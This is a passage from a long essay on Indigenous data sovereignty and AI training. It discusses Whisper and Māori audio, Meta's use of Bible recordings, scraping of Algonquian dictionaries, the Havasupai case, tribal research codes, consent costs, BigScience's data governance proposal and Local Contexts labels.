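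The dispute soon reached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed that those responsible for Whisper decide with Māori how others may use their data, then retrain the model without the language. The user sanchit-gandhi replied that OpenAI had released its models but kept the training data private, so only OpenAI could retrain them. He suggested a setting that would stop the model from ever choosing Māori as its output language, which would not remove anything the model had learned.

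A user named mahelona then clarified that the critics wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it. They were not asking for a copy. OpenAI could answer most of these questions with a list of websites, without disclosing any recordings.

Removing the 1,381 hours of Māori would have reduced the training data by only about 0.2 per cent. The obstacle was the cost of retraining, which OpenAI could have avoided by asking permission before training.

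#### Benefit, ownership and a Māori dissenter

Whisper's usefulness varies by language, which limits the otherwise fair argument that scraping benefits the people whose languages a speech recogniser handles. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested several versions of Whisper on oral histories in English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori. Whisper produced good first drafts of the English, but some versions did poorly at detecting and transcribing the other languages. The paper recommends that oral historians spend their time correcting those passages, which requires help from people who speak the languages.

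Some critics would object even if the models were more accurate. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, accepts in Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026) that overseas companies have the resources to make models that work well. He objects that they "scraped all of that data with no input from us" and that Māori do not own the result. Because Māori pass on knowledge mainly through language, he sees foreign companies gaining more and more control over how that knowledge is shared. Te Hiku Media took a similar position. It got a much better model by tuning Whisper on its own recordings, but said it would not put that model into service.

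The Māori writer Karaitiana Taiuru puts only part of the blame overseas. He calls Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their own language, citing Māori translators who coined terms for phones and printers but did not share them, and an online dictionary that charges its users. In his view, nobody protests until the practice threatens a Māori-owned business.

This is a good argument against treating every Māori company as the voice of Māori people, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI. Māori can dispute among themselves whether publishers should charge for a dictionary, and those publishers have to live with their neighbours' opinion of them. Māori have no comparable influence over OpenAI in San Francisco.

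### Meta and the recorded New Testament

OpenAI trained Whisper on whatever captioned audio it could find on the web. Meta wanted to cover languages that hardly appear there, so it chose the New Testament, which people had already translated and read aloud in more than a thousand languages.

Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) name their sources in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, which OpenAI did not do. They took text and audio from Faith Comes By Hearing, a Christian organisation that produces audio Bibles, and from goto.bible and bible.com. These sources provided 1,626 recordings in 1,362 languages, about 55,000 hours in all. The team used software to align the audio with the text and split each chapter into verses of about twelve seconds. After discarding poor matches, they had 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages, or roughly 40 hours for each. Meta used this data to build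 models that transcribe speech and others that produce it. It also used a separate collection of audio without text to build a model that can identify 4,017 languages.

Academic researchers had already drawn on the same Faith Comes By Hearing site for *MaSS* (2019), a data set of spoken Bible verses. According to the paper, only native speakers took part in the recordings, sometimes in the field, and the producers might add background music after talking with the community. The communities therefore had some say in the recordings, but they were making an audio Bible for their own people to listen to. Someone who gladly read scripture for that purpose could still object to a technology company using the recording to build a synthetic voice.

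Pratap and colleagues note that most recordings have a single reader, which suits speech synthesis, and they chose one recording per dialect or script to avoid adding speakers. The synthetic voice of a language may therefore closely resemble one real person, a problem that text does not raise. Willison relays Meta's example of Tatuyo, which has only a few hundred speakers, many of whom would probably recognise the reader.

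#### Meta's account

Meta justifies the project by arguing that speech technology serves only about a hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that this may hasten the loss of the rest. Pratap and colleagues hope to make a small contribution to preserving linguistic diversity. On 54 languages in the FLEURS test, their recogniser made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper, with a small fraction of the labelled data. Most of the languages the project covers had no speech technology before.

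According to Engadget's *Meta’s open-source speech AI recognizes over 4,000 spoken languages*, Meta also tested whether training a model on scripture would make it produce more religious language, and found that it did not. A plausible explanation is that Meta's recogniser works out letters from short stretches of sound, so it has less freedom than a chatbot to supply likely words. Most of the people reading scripture in the recordings are men, but the company found that the model performed equally well on women's voices.

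These tests address bias, but the communities' main concern is permission. A Canadian linguist who works with Algonquian communities pointed out that Meta's paper covers Indigenous languages of Canada but doesn't report that anyone gave permission, and that Meta didn't have speakers evaluate the synthetic speech. The lack of evaluation weakens Meta's claim to be helping preserve languages. Only speakers can tell whether a synthetic voice gets the sounds wrong, and one that does could do harm if learners imitate it.

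Faith Comes By Hearing could have given Meta rights over the recordings, as the archive could have for the elder's winter story. But a missionary organisation is not a representative institution of the Tatuyo, so it could not have consented on their behalf.

Meta released the models under a licence that forbids commercial use. This protects communities from some resale, and OpenAI's open release of Whisper included no equivalent. It is still odd that Meta could set conditions on the models when the communities had no chance to set any on the use of their voices. Asking more than a thousand communities for permission would have taken years, but Meta could have started with those that wanted the tools and added others as they agreed.

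### The Algonquian dictionaries in 2023

Both cases involve large companies and audio that was already on public websites. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project in Canada had trouble with people who knew whose data they were handling.

The Algonquian languages, which include Cree and Innu, are spoken from the Atlantic to the Rocky Mountains. For more than twenty years, linguists and community editors have built shared websites for them with dictionaries, verb guides, lessons and oral stories. The project supports twelve dictionaries, and its linguistic atlas contains 25,108 sound files from 68 speakers in 58 communities. The public can search these resources, but the underlying databases are stored on protected servers in Canada, and each language group has separate access to its own.

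#### An extraction after refusal

A computer science professor wanted to build machine translation for one of the languages. The professor had approached Indigenous organisations and scholars several times, and they had said they were not interested in AI translation at the moment. In March 2023, the professor's students asked the dictionary's editors for full access to the databases. The editors told them they needed permission from the language group.

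The team went ahead without permission, extracted all the dictionary's example sentences in three languages, which the public site does not offer as a set, and ran their experiments on them. In October 2023 they presented the results at a conference that one of the dictionary's Indigenous editors happened to attend, and claimed to have collaborated with the Indigenous group.

The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors then signed a joint letter asking the team to delete the data from all repositories, corpora and backups, and to stop describing the work as a collaboration. They also reminded the team of the OCAP principles.

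The team knew which people to ask, asked them and ignored the answer, so this was not an accident of scale. Many people in the debate about web data assume that developers would seek consent if they could identify the right body, but this team had identified it. The false claim of collaboration caused separate harm because it implied to other researchers that the community had agreed.

#### A request that the community refused

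Between July and October of the same year, linguists at a European university who were using AI to study how word forms change over time approached the project properly. Most of their data came from Indo-European languages, and they wanted to reduce that bias by adding Algonquian verb guides and a dictionary of the reconstructed ancestor language.

The linguists asked the project whether they could have the data as spreadsheet files or, if not, scrape the site. They also asked whether they could include the material in an archive that might become open. After several messages and a video call, the two sides drafted a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP, and the linguists submitted it to the Indigenous group.

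The group said no, because of what the other team had done. The linguists accepted this and left Algonquian languages out of their research.

The group's decision was reasonable, because the community had just seen one academic team disregard its answer and had little way to enforce an agreement with another. But the outcome was perverse. The researchers who ignored a refusal got their data and a conference paper, while those who asked got nothing. Each time developers scrape data without permission, they make the next honest request from other developers less likely to succeed.

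The linguists' offer had its own weakness, since their grant included no money to compensate the community. But the procedure worked, because the community saw the terms before anyone took anything and its refusal was effective.

#### A contractor that copied the stories

The remaining incident began in the winter and spring of 2023, when a private web design company offered to improve the look of an oral story database that an Indigenous institution had built with the project between 2010 and 2013. The person who signed the contract did not know how the database worked behind its public pages.

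The company scraped the audio, video and text from the public site without ever asking for the original files. It rebuilt the database with many mistakes and put the copy on a commercial server whose terms nobody in the community knows for certain. The institution paid a large sum for this, and the project estimates that a tenth of the money would probably have paid for a proper update.

The company had a contract and was not training AI, but it left a faulty copy of the community's stories on a commercial host, outside the project's protected servers. If a crawler later copies that site, the stories and their errors go into the training data. The signed contract would also look like consent to anyone who checked, though the person who signed it did not understand what the company was going to do.

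#### How the project responded

Well-meaning people can also introduce errors. In late 2023, a social service in Quebec's prison system asked the project for help with a text in Cree syllabics, the script many Cree people use. The text was French written in syllabics, and Cree prisoners could not understand it. Staff had used a tool that converts letters into syllabics, thinking it translated. A language filter that recognised the script could easily label such a page as Cree.

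The project has become less open since these events. It stopped some of its work on search optimisation, open-source practices and free open access. Its website notice at first prohibited scraping "without permission", but the project dropped those words because it had too few staff to handle permission requests. People make more than a million dictionary searches a year on these sites, and most of those searches have nothing to do with AI. When a project becomes less open to keep scrapers out, it therefore also disadvantages learners and teachers.

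### The common routes

In each of these cases, people had made the material available for one purpose, and someone with technical skill used it for another. The routes differ in who agreed to what.

Missionary texts supply much of the data for the smallest languages, because missionaries spent decades translating and recording where companies saw no market. Recordings of these texts make up nearly all of Meta's labelled speech, and the texts make up much of the text used to train language identification software. The readers and translators usually agreed to the work in order to spread a religious message. Many languages have no other recording of comparable length with a matching text, so developers who want wide coverage have a strong incentive to use the missionary ones.

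**Archives, dictionaries and teaching sites** contain less data, but of higher quality. They pair words with meanings and speech with transcripts, which developers need. These pairings also help learners, so a community can't easily share the material with learners while keeping scrapers out. This is also the material communities are most likely to have made themselves, with their own money and their elders' time.

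**Parliamentary records** have a better claim to free use than the other routes. Pratap and colleagues mention political speech among the usual sources of multilingual speech data, and some legislatures, such as Nunavut's in Canada, work in an Indigenous language. Politicians speak for the record and expect the public to quote them, but witnesses may not expect this. An elder who describes a burial site to a committee in order to protect it has not offered that knowledge for general use, yet it appears in the transcript alongside the minister's speech and in the same format.

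**Academic data sets** carry material from one user to another. A researcher aligns and cleans some recordings, then publishes the result so that others don't have to repeat the work. Later users may know only the data set's name. The better data sets start with new recordings. According to sanchit-gandhi, FLEURS consists of recordings of native speakers reading aloud 3,001 sentences translated from English. Those speakers at least knew they were being recorded for a data set, though they could consent only for themselves.

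Open licences settle copyright, and developers tend not to seek any further permission. But the rights holder who grants the licence is often a university, publisher or collector, not the storytellers' community. Communities also choose open licences themselves, for instance to get schoolbooks to scattered speakers, but those that did so before 2022 could hardly have had foundation models in mind.

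Of these routes, the teaching sites deserve the most concern. Legislatures and missions will keep publishing no matter what AI companies do, but a small language project can respond to scraping only by restricting access, which mostly shuts out the people it was built for.

### What outsiders cannot find out

These cases give little idea of how much Indigenous data AI companies hold, because they are only the ones somebody happened to notice. Te Hiku Media found out from a line in a chart, and a dictionary editor found out at a conference. The Algonquian project suspects that others extracted its data in 2023, but it describes only the incidents it can prove.

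The sample is also biased towards developers who disclosed something. OpenAI drew criticism over Māori because it published the number of hours of data it used for each language, and Meta drew criticism because it named its sources. When a company publishes nothing, communities have no disclosures to check for their languages. If public criticism is the main penalty, it falls on the more open developers and encourages the rest to stay silent.

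Listing the languages in a training set would not be enough, as the Welsh error shows. Someone also has to listen to a sample of the recordings, and for Māori that means Māori speakers. Training data for text models is usually even harder to check. A chatbot that writes fluent te reo has certainly learned from Māori text, but its fluency doesn't show whether that text came from a government website, a newspaper or a family's private stories that someone else put online.

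Researchers also object to secrecy for reasons unrelated to Indigenous rights. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), who built Dolphin, a speech model focused on Eastern languages, complain that undisclosed data methods prevent others from reproducing published results. They point to the Open Whisper-style Speech Model, whose developers made their training process fully reproducible, as an example. The technology therefore does not require secrecy.

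OpenAI could probably have answered Te Hiku Media's question about where the recordings came from. Radford and colleagues describe grouping the training data by source, ranking the sources by size and error rate, and inspecting them by hand to remove low-quality ones, which required a record of where the audio came from.

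## Asking a people for consent, and the limits at web scale

The most developed practice of collective consent comes from the United States, where Native nations regulate outside researchers. A tribe's government adopts a research code, and each researcher signs an agreement under it. Each agreement covers one study, while a web crawl collects pages about many peoples at once.

### The Havasupai blood samples

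The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the community since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. The Arizona Court of Appeals recounts what followed in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), reading the evidence in the tribe's favour as the procedure required. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai probably would not be interested, but he did not rule it out, and she almost immediately applied for a grant to study it.

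According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990. The consent form was broader and described a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The court counted more than 200 donors by 1992. Accounts differ on whether donors signed the form. *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that about 400 people gave samples by 1994 and that all of them signed it, but *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports that the researchers obtained no written consent and spoke only of diabetes.

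By late 1991 Markow had found too little genetic variation among the Havasupai to explain the disease. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples without telling the tribe. The blood supplied data for at least four doctoral dissertations and for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration work contradicts the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. In March 2003 a tribal member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had got the donors' permission, but received no clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

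The tribe and 52 of its members sued. A federal court dismissed the tribe's claims on its members' behalf, and a state court then ended both cases because the plaintiffs' formal notices lacked facts to support the sums they demanded. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that decision without ruling on whether anyone had misused the blood. The university's regents settled in April 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) reports that they agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each, and promised to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development. The regents also agreed to return the remaining blood, which The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* described as perhaps the most important term. Markow has maintained that the settlement did not condemn the researchers.

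The consent form arguably covered schizophrenia, as a behavioural or medical disorder, but not migration. The council's approval was narrower and covered neither. A research code addresses this by putting the collective approval in writing and making it binding even where individual consent forms allow more.

Some codes are older than the dispute. The Mohawk Nation of Akwesasne wrote its review protocol in 1996, and the Navajo Nation adopted its code and suspended genetic research in 2002. Others came soon after the Havasupai found out, including those of the Ho-Chunk Nation in 2005 and two other Arizona tribes, the Pascua Yaqui Tribe in 2008 and the Gila River Indian Community in 2009. The timing suggests that the case encouraged other tribes to write codes, but *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* (Calac and Mackey, 2025) attributes these protections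 to many instances of questionable research rather than one.

### What a research agreement contains

A researcher seeks permission from the tribal council, the tribe's own review board, or an outside body that reviews research for the tribe, such as a tribal college or the federal Indian Health Service. Tribal leaders and health officers often decide what data the study may collect before the researcher formally applies. The study also needs each participant's consent.

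The application states the purpose of the study and who will benefit. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2022) quote many codes in *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles*. The Ho-Chunk Nation asks applicants to describe the expected benefits to the Nation, to Indian people generally and to society. The Cherokee Nation requires research to address Cherokee needs.

The next clause limits secondary use, which is any use beyond the stated purpose. Applicants to the Ho-Chunk must say whether they are considering later uses of any specimens they keep. At Gila River, they must explain what control the community will have over future use of the data and how it will exercise that control. A tribe can give broad consent, which covers later studies too, or require a new request each time. For *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, Garrison and Carroll (2023) interviewed 42 tribal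 leaders, health professionals and policy experts, and one leader wanted fresh, active consent for every new study. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 sets of guidelines, found that some suggested broad consent for "future research", which lets the researcher decide what the phrase covers.

Under the Navajo code, research data about Navajo people and culture are "inalienable intellectual properties of the Navajo people". Nobody can sell or give away inalienable property, so a researcher can hold the data only on the Navajo Nation's terms. The Ho-Chunk code also covers research on materials held anywhere in the world if the Ho-Chunk Nation has a claim to them.

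Before publication, the tribe usually reads the manuscript. It may ask the researchers to change the wording or remove details that identify the community, and one code lets the tribe keep information about its traditions or spiritual beliefs out of print. A council could use this power to suppress a finding that embarrassed it. Another leader whom Garrison and Carroll interviewed did not want tribal leaders trying to control information, because that can hurt a whole population. A review clause limited to factual errors, identifying details and restricted knowledge would provide most of the protection with much less risk.

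Finally, the agreement specifies what happens to the material. The Cherokee Nation asks for a plan to dispose of the data. Other tribes require researchers to return all data when the study ends, and to return specimens or destroy them in a culturally appropriate way.

#### How common these clauses are

Carroll, Plevel and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the CARE Principles from tribal research policies to benefit sharing*, analysed laws, policies and application forms collected from 26 tribes up to June 2021. By their coding, 15 tribes ask about benefits to the tribe as a whole, as distinct from benefits to individual participants. Twelve charge for research permits, eight claim or negotiate intellectual property, and seven ask for royalties. Only three restrict commercial use or require separate permission for it.

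The sample is small compared with the more than 570 federally recognised tribes, and it could not include tribes without written rules. Carroll and colleagues found the documents weakest on the CARE principles of responsibility and ethics, and they call for more guidance on the ethical future use of data. This is the most worrying gap for AI, because training nearly always reuses data collected for another purpose.

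Calac and Mackey searched for articles on Indigenous data and health research from 2013 to 2024. They screened 371 and kept 41, of which 23 contained a framework or guidelines. Eleven dealt with genetics, and only two gave specific guidance on digital health and online multimedia data, so geneticists will find far more help in this literature than AI developers will. Calac and Mackey conclude that broad consent conflicts with Indigenous data sovereignty because it reduces the role of the tribal board and increases the risk of commercial exploitation.

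One of their examples is the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which researchers have long used to model diabetes in a Native population of the Southwest. Data scientists later used the same records to train algorithms that predict manhole fires and sewer explosions in New York City. This reuse probably harmed nobody, but it didn't benefit the people in the dataset, and a consent form for a diabetes study would not have mentioned it.

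### The same clauses in pretraining

The approval clause works when a developer knows where its material comes from. A company that wants a nation's recorded stories can apply to the nation's board, as a linguist would. A company that downloads a general web archive has no list of communities to apply to, and it usually learns what the archive contains only after copying it, if at all.

Stating the purpose is harder. "To train a general-purpose model" is far broader than the purpose on the consent form in the Havasupai case, because it could include medical advice, advertising, homework and surveillance. A developer can't list all the uses in advance, because its customers will invent many of them. But it can specify which recordings it will use, in which training run, and on what terms it will release the model. A board can assess that description and rule out particular uses, such as imitating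 a speaker's voice.

Whether anyone can enforce such a limit depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prohibit a use and watch for violations, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with Whisper. Publishing training data has a similar drawback: communities can search the Olmo 3 data for their own material, but everyone else can copy that material and keep it. A community that wants to inspect a training set would do better to negotiate private access than to demand publication.

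A nation can keep ownership of its recordings and license them for training. Ownership of the resulting model is more complicated, because training mixes the influence of every document into the same weights, so no separable part belongs to one nation. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine want community collaborators to own both data and models entirely (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, 2026). That is reasonable for a speech model built from one nation's recordings. When the recordings are a tiny fraction of a general model's data, the nation has a good claim to set conditions on their use but a weak claim to own the whole model.

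Review before publication also changes, because a board can read a whole manuscript but can only sample what a model might produce. The board could still list restricted stories and test the model on them before release. If the model retells one, the board has a strong reason to object. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a differently worded question might still produce the story.

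Return and destruction are the hardest conditions to apply to AI training. The Havasupai could recover their remaining blood because it was in vials in a university freezer. A developer can delete its copy of a recording, but that does not change a model already trained on it. A nation that would require the return of its data at the end of a study should treat permission to train as permanent unless the developer can show otherwise.

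### Who can answer for a people

The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors suggest that communities ask technology companies how they verify that the speakers they work with have "the mandate and authority" to share their community's information. A speaker doesn't gain that authority by being fluent, working at a university or having a contract with the company.

#### Shared languages and rival institutions

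Several tribes speak Lakota, and they disagree about how to write it. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026), a study of software for reading old Lakota texts, describes a spelling system created by the Lakota Language Consortium. Many community members object to setting any standard for a language that is spoken in so many ways. They also object to the consortium, an outside body that sought copyrights over cultural materials. The Standing Rock community nevertheless adopted the system because it is easier to teach, and calls it the "suggested" spelling.

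A developer seeking consent from "the Lakota" could easily approach the consortium, which has an official-sounding name and well-organised material. Its agreement might settle copyright in its textbooks, but it could not give consent for any Lakota nation. Standing Rock could consent to the use of its own material, but not on behalf of other Lakota communities.

When several nations speak the same language, each should control the use of its own recordings and texts in AI, but none should be able to veto the use of another's. A developer could then teach a model the language using material from the nations that agreed. The developer should still consult the others, because the model will affect how outsiders write and hear their language too. Requiring every nation's consent would let one refusal stop all the others from building tools with their own words, while accepting one nation's consent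 for all would let the most willing nation decide for the rest.

Authority can also be divided within a nation. The Karuk Tribe's protocol reserves some knowledge for its rightful owners and restricts access to it at certain times, much as the elder's people do with the winter story. A council might have the right to license a health survey but not a ceremony that belongs to one family. Researchers therefore have to ask, as Calac and Mackey advise, who may disclose each kind of material. That person may be an elder rather than an elected official.

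When two bodies with plausible claims to speak for a people disagree about consent, a developer should leave out the disputed material until the people settle the matter. This gives a rival institution some power to obstruct, but the developer can add the material to its next model later, and it can't easily remove what a model has learned. The exclusion should cover only the disputed material, so that a disagreement over ceremonial songs doesn't keep a nation's school lessons out of a model the nation wants.

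#### Peoples without a recognised government

Recognition by a state gives a tribe legal powers over research, but a people's rights under the UN Declaration do not depend on it. Native Hawaiians and many tribes have no federally recognised government. Carroll and colleagues cite the National Congress of American Indians, which holds that researchers must set up an approval process with tribal oversight even where a tribe has no formal one. This duty is right, but it gives outsiders a lot of influence over who is treated as the leadership. A developer should look for a body that members already accept, such as a cultural committee, rather than assemble a panel of friendly individuals and call it the community.

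In many countries the state runs the language project. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes one such project, which recorded languages of Bangladesh under a director acting for the Bangladesh Computer Council, a government body. The team held community meetings at every site before collecting any data and obtained informed consent from every speaker, but it left community control and the right to withdraw data to later phases. Asking for consent was far better than scraping, but the speakers had to decide without knowing who would govern their recordings or whether they could get them back.

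#### Members who live elsewhere

About 78 per cent of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands, and about 60 per cent live mainly in cities, according to census figures that Carroll and colleagues cite. Many, but not all, are tribal citizens. A tribal board's authority is clearest on the reservation, so some tribes have extended their codes to claim authority over materials wherever they are. Others claim authority over studies in which their citizens take part, particularly when the study concerns their tribal affiliation.

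Grantees of All of Us, a large US government health research programme, began recruiting in areas with large Native populations before anyone had consulted tribal governments. After a hastily formed tribal committee advised it, the programme paused active recruitment. It now names a participant's tribe only if that tribe has an agreement with the programme, so tribal members living in cities can volunteer without their nation being named in a study it never approved.

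That compromise does not work for text and speech, because a recording in Lakota identifies the people even if the file does not name them. Here the type of content matters more than where the speaker lives. A Lakota woman in Denver can license her own diary, but living there does not give her the right to license a restricted ceremony.

#### Dissenters

Tribal research needs both collective and individual permission, so a member can always stay out of a study the council has approved but may not be able to join one it has refused. The same rule for AI would let a storyteller withhold her recordings from a project her nation supports. It should not let the nation stop her from licensing her own opinions or memories, for the same reasons that the nation should not stop a member from criticising her council.

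*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), which includes an interview study, reports that many communities do not require permission, though working out whom to ask can be difficult. Its interviewees generally wanted the community to have access to the data and results. Some people asked only that researchers inform speakers about new technology. Developers cannot tell which communities feel this way without contacting them, so these findings are not a reason to stop asking.

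### What asking would cost

Nobody has run an opt-in programme for a foundation model across hundreds of Indigenous communities, so the following calculation uses illustrative round figures. Suppose a developer approaches 500 communities. Each request takes 200 hours of staff time and 150 hours of the community's time, and the developer pays $100 an hour for both.

| Illustrative item | Per community | 500 communities |
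|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff time | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Travel and interpreters | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Payment for the community's time | $15,000 | $7.5 million |
| **Total cost to the developer** | **$45,000** | **$22.5 million** |
| Community's time if one developer asks | 150 hours | 75,000 hours |
| Community's time if 20 developers ask | 3,000 hours | 1.5 million hours |

Asking 500 communities, at $22.5 million, would add a little over 2 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar model. Even if the true figure were three times as high, a company spending that much could not plausibly call it prohibitive. Small developers spend far less on training. The larger Olmo 3 model took up to about 1.2 million processor-hours to train, or some $2.3 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Asking the communities would cost nearly ten times as much. A strict opt-in rule would therefore fall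 hardest on non-profit developers, including those that publish their data, unless they used fewer sources or shared the work of asking.

The estimate leaves out the cost of identifying which web pages concern which people, and that cost could easily exceed everything in the table. It also covers only a fraction of the world's Indigenous peoples. At the same price per community, 5,000 communities would cost $225 million.

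Asking for consent also takes time. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports how long ordinary, non-tribal ethics review took at a group of US medical centres. The median was 60 days to prepare an application and another 32 working days to get approval, or about three and a half months in total. *Challenges and recommendations to improve institutional review boards' review of community-engaged research* found that studies needing approval from several boards, including tribal ones, take longer. A developer could send all its requests at once, but it would have to start well before it finalized its training data.

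#### The burden on communities

If 20 developers asked in the same year, each community would need about 1.7 full-time staff just to reply, and few have them. The editors of the Algonquian dictionaries, whose project is better organised than most, stopped inviting permission requests because they lacked the staff to handle them. *Conducting Research with Tribal Communities* observes that a tribe rarely has adequate staff and processes ready when a federal grant arrives. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Through data governance tribes protect digital land and build tribal economies*, Traci Morris of the American Indian Policy Institute lists the posts that tribal governments still need to create, including data governance officers and AI ethics reviewers.

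If developers paid for the review, 20 requests a year would bring each community $300,000, enough to pay the staff in this example. Developers should pay whether the community agrees or refuses, since paying only for agreement would pressure it to say yes. A community might still prefer that its best-qualified people teach children or run a clinic rather than review requests.

Much of the burden on a community also depends on whether its silence counts as refusal or permission. Under opt-in, if a community is too busy to answer, the developer must leave its material out. The community may miss a useful tool, but it keeps control. Under opt-out, the community has to discover every developer and object to each one. The shortage of staff to handle requests is therefore a much stronger argument against opt-out than against opt-in, though it is sometimes a reason to doubt that consent can work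 at all.

### Ways to make consent workable

#### Standing bodies and delegated answers

The most obvious way to reduce the number of requests is to have one body answer many of them. For *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Hutchinson and Heldreth (2024) interviewed 17 researchers who work on language technology with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. They recommend working through community representative bodies, which already have relationships with members and can balance the power of a research team better than an individual speaker can. Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, so this is mainly evidence of what researchers have found workable.

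If 25 regional bodies answered for the 500 communities in the example, the developer's bill would fall to about $1.1 million. Much of that saving would not be real, because each body would still have to consult 20 communities, and it would be under pressure not to. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* (2026) points out that the 575 federally recognised tribes could take 575 different approaches to AI. A national council that consented for all of them would save developers money by overriding the tribes that refused.

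Tiered consent can preserve those differences. A nation would sort its material in advance into what anyone may use, what requires a request, and what no outsider may have. It could let a regional body decide routine requests within written limits, and decide the sensitive ones itself. Māori already distinguish between open data and data under controlled access, which is a basis for such tiers.

Delegation resembles broad consent because the nation agrees to some uses before it knows their details. Under broad consent, however, researchers decide whether a new project fits the original consent form, as the users of the Havasupai samples in effect did. Under delegation, that decision belongs to an agent whom the nation appoints and can replace. This protects the nation only if it hears about the agent's decisions and can revoke the agent's authority quickly.

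#### Consent renewed at each release

The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors ask for "continued" consent throughout a project, including before anyone deploys or distributes a model. This suits model development fairly well, because developers assemble a training mix for each major model and can report what they plan to use and ask again each time. A refusal would keep the material out of the next model but would not change the previous one.

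Asking communities about every minor update would overwhelm them. It would make more sense to require developers to renew consent when they train a new model from scratch, publish weights for a model they had kept on their own servers, or add a sensitive ability such as synthetic speech. Permission should lapse if nobody answers, because automatic renewal would turn the arrangement into opt-out. The lapse rule would also give developers a reason to pay for a standing office, since they would lose the data if it closed.

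#### BigScience's network of hosts

The most detailed proposal for language data came from BigScience, a year-long workshop in which more than 1,000 people from 60 countries collaborated on a large multilingual model. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the freely copied data set with a network of six kinds of participant.

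Rights-holders decide whether to share their data. Providers, such as archives or publishers, bring the data into the network. Hosts store it, preferably in a place whose law and culture resemble the provider's, and give modelers access to train models on it. A Data Stewardship Organization gives all these parties a forum and supplies standard contracts and tools. Helpers, including lawyers and advocacy groups, advise on the law and on the interests of people the data affects.

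Contracts connect the participants. Each participant must pass on the conditions it received, a rule that Jernite and colleagues call "contractual flow-down", and may add its own. If a provider allows only research use, the host must put that limit in its agreement with the modeler. The modeler may not distribute the data, and the host can require it to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed period. When a rights-holder asks for removal, the host deletes the item, and modelers replace their old copies at the next refresh.

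For the winter story, the university archive would be the provider and might keep the translation with a nearby host. If the elder's people objected, the host could delete the story, and no homework site would have a copy from the network. Providers could also write their own licences. Jernite and colleagues cite a Māori data sovereignty licence as an example. The Data Stewardship Organization would sort licences into types, so that a modeler combining a hundred collections would not have to interpret each contract separately.

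The proposal is weaker on collective authority. It lists control by "individuals and communities" among its values, but it describes rights-holders as individuals, organisations or companies, and it ties removal to personal information and commercial rights. The elder's people may have no personal information or commercial rights in the translation. The archive could then lawfully add the story to the network, and nobody would be entitled to remove it. BigScience could fix this by requiring providers to get the relevant nation's approval before adding Indigenous material, and by accepting removal requests from that nation whether or not it holds copyright.

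The network also binds only those who join. A developer that dislikes the terms can still download Common Crawl for free, so the hosts need to offer something better, such as accurate transcripts checked by speakers. Indigenous communities are well placed to supply these, which gives them some bargaining power over new material, though little over what is already on the web.

A sensible programme would begin with a community that wants a tool and has a body that can give or refuse consent. Cooper and colleagues recommend that projects start with one or two communities and then adapt the shared technical parts for others, though they acknowledge that researchers are under pressure to cover many languages at once. Starting small also lets later communities see how the developer treated earlier ones before they decide whether to join.

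## Provenance labels and signals to web crawlers

A community's decision about its data has to stay attached to the data, because most later users will never see the agreement behind it. Labels attach the community's conditions to a particular item, such as a recording or a data set, while crawler signals attach a site owner's conditions to a website. Operators build their crawlers to read the signals, so they can easily miss the conditions in a community's labels.

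### Labels from communities and Notices from institutions

The best-known labels come from Local Contexts, which Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010 to help communities with intellectual property problems in cultural collections. Local Contexts has been a non-profit under Navajo Nation law since 2022. Its Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels cover cultural material, and its Biocultural (BC) Labels cover collections and data from living things and the lands they come from.

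*Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 30 Labels into three groups. Provenance Labels name the community the material comes from, protocol Labels give the community's rules for sharing it, and permission Labels state which uses the community allows. Each Label has a fixed icon, title and identifier, but the community writes the text.

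Local Contexts' *TK and BC Labels Information and Activity Packet* (2023) includes Labels for material that belongs to a clan or family, is restricted to women or to men, or is secret or sacred. The Seasonal Label would suit the elder's winter story. A community can also express approval by applying the Verified Label when it is satisfied with how its material appears and with the conditions for access (Local Contexts, 2023).

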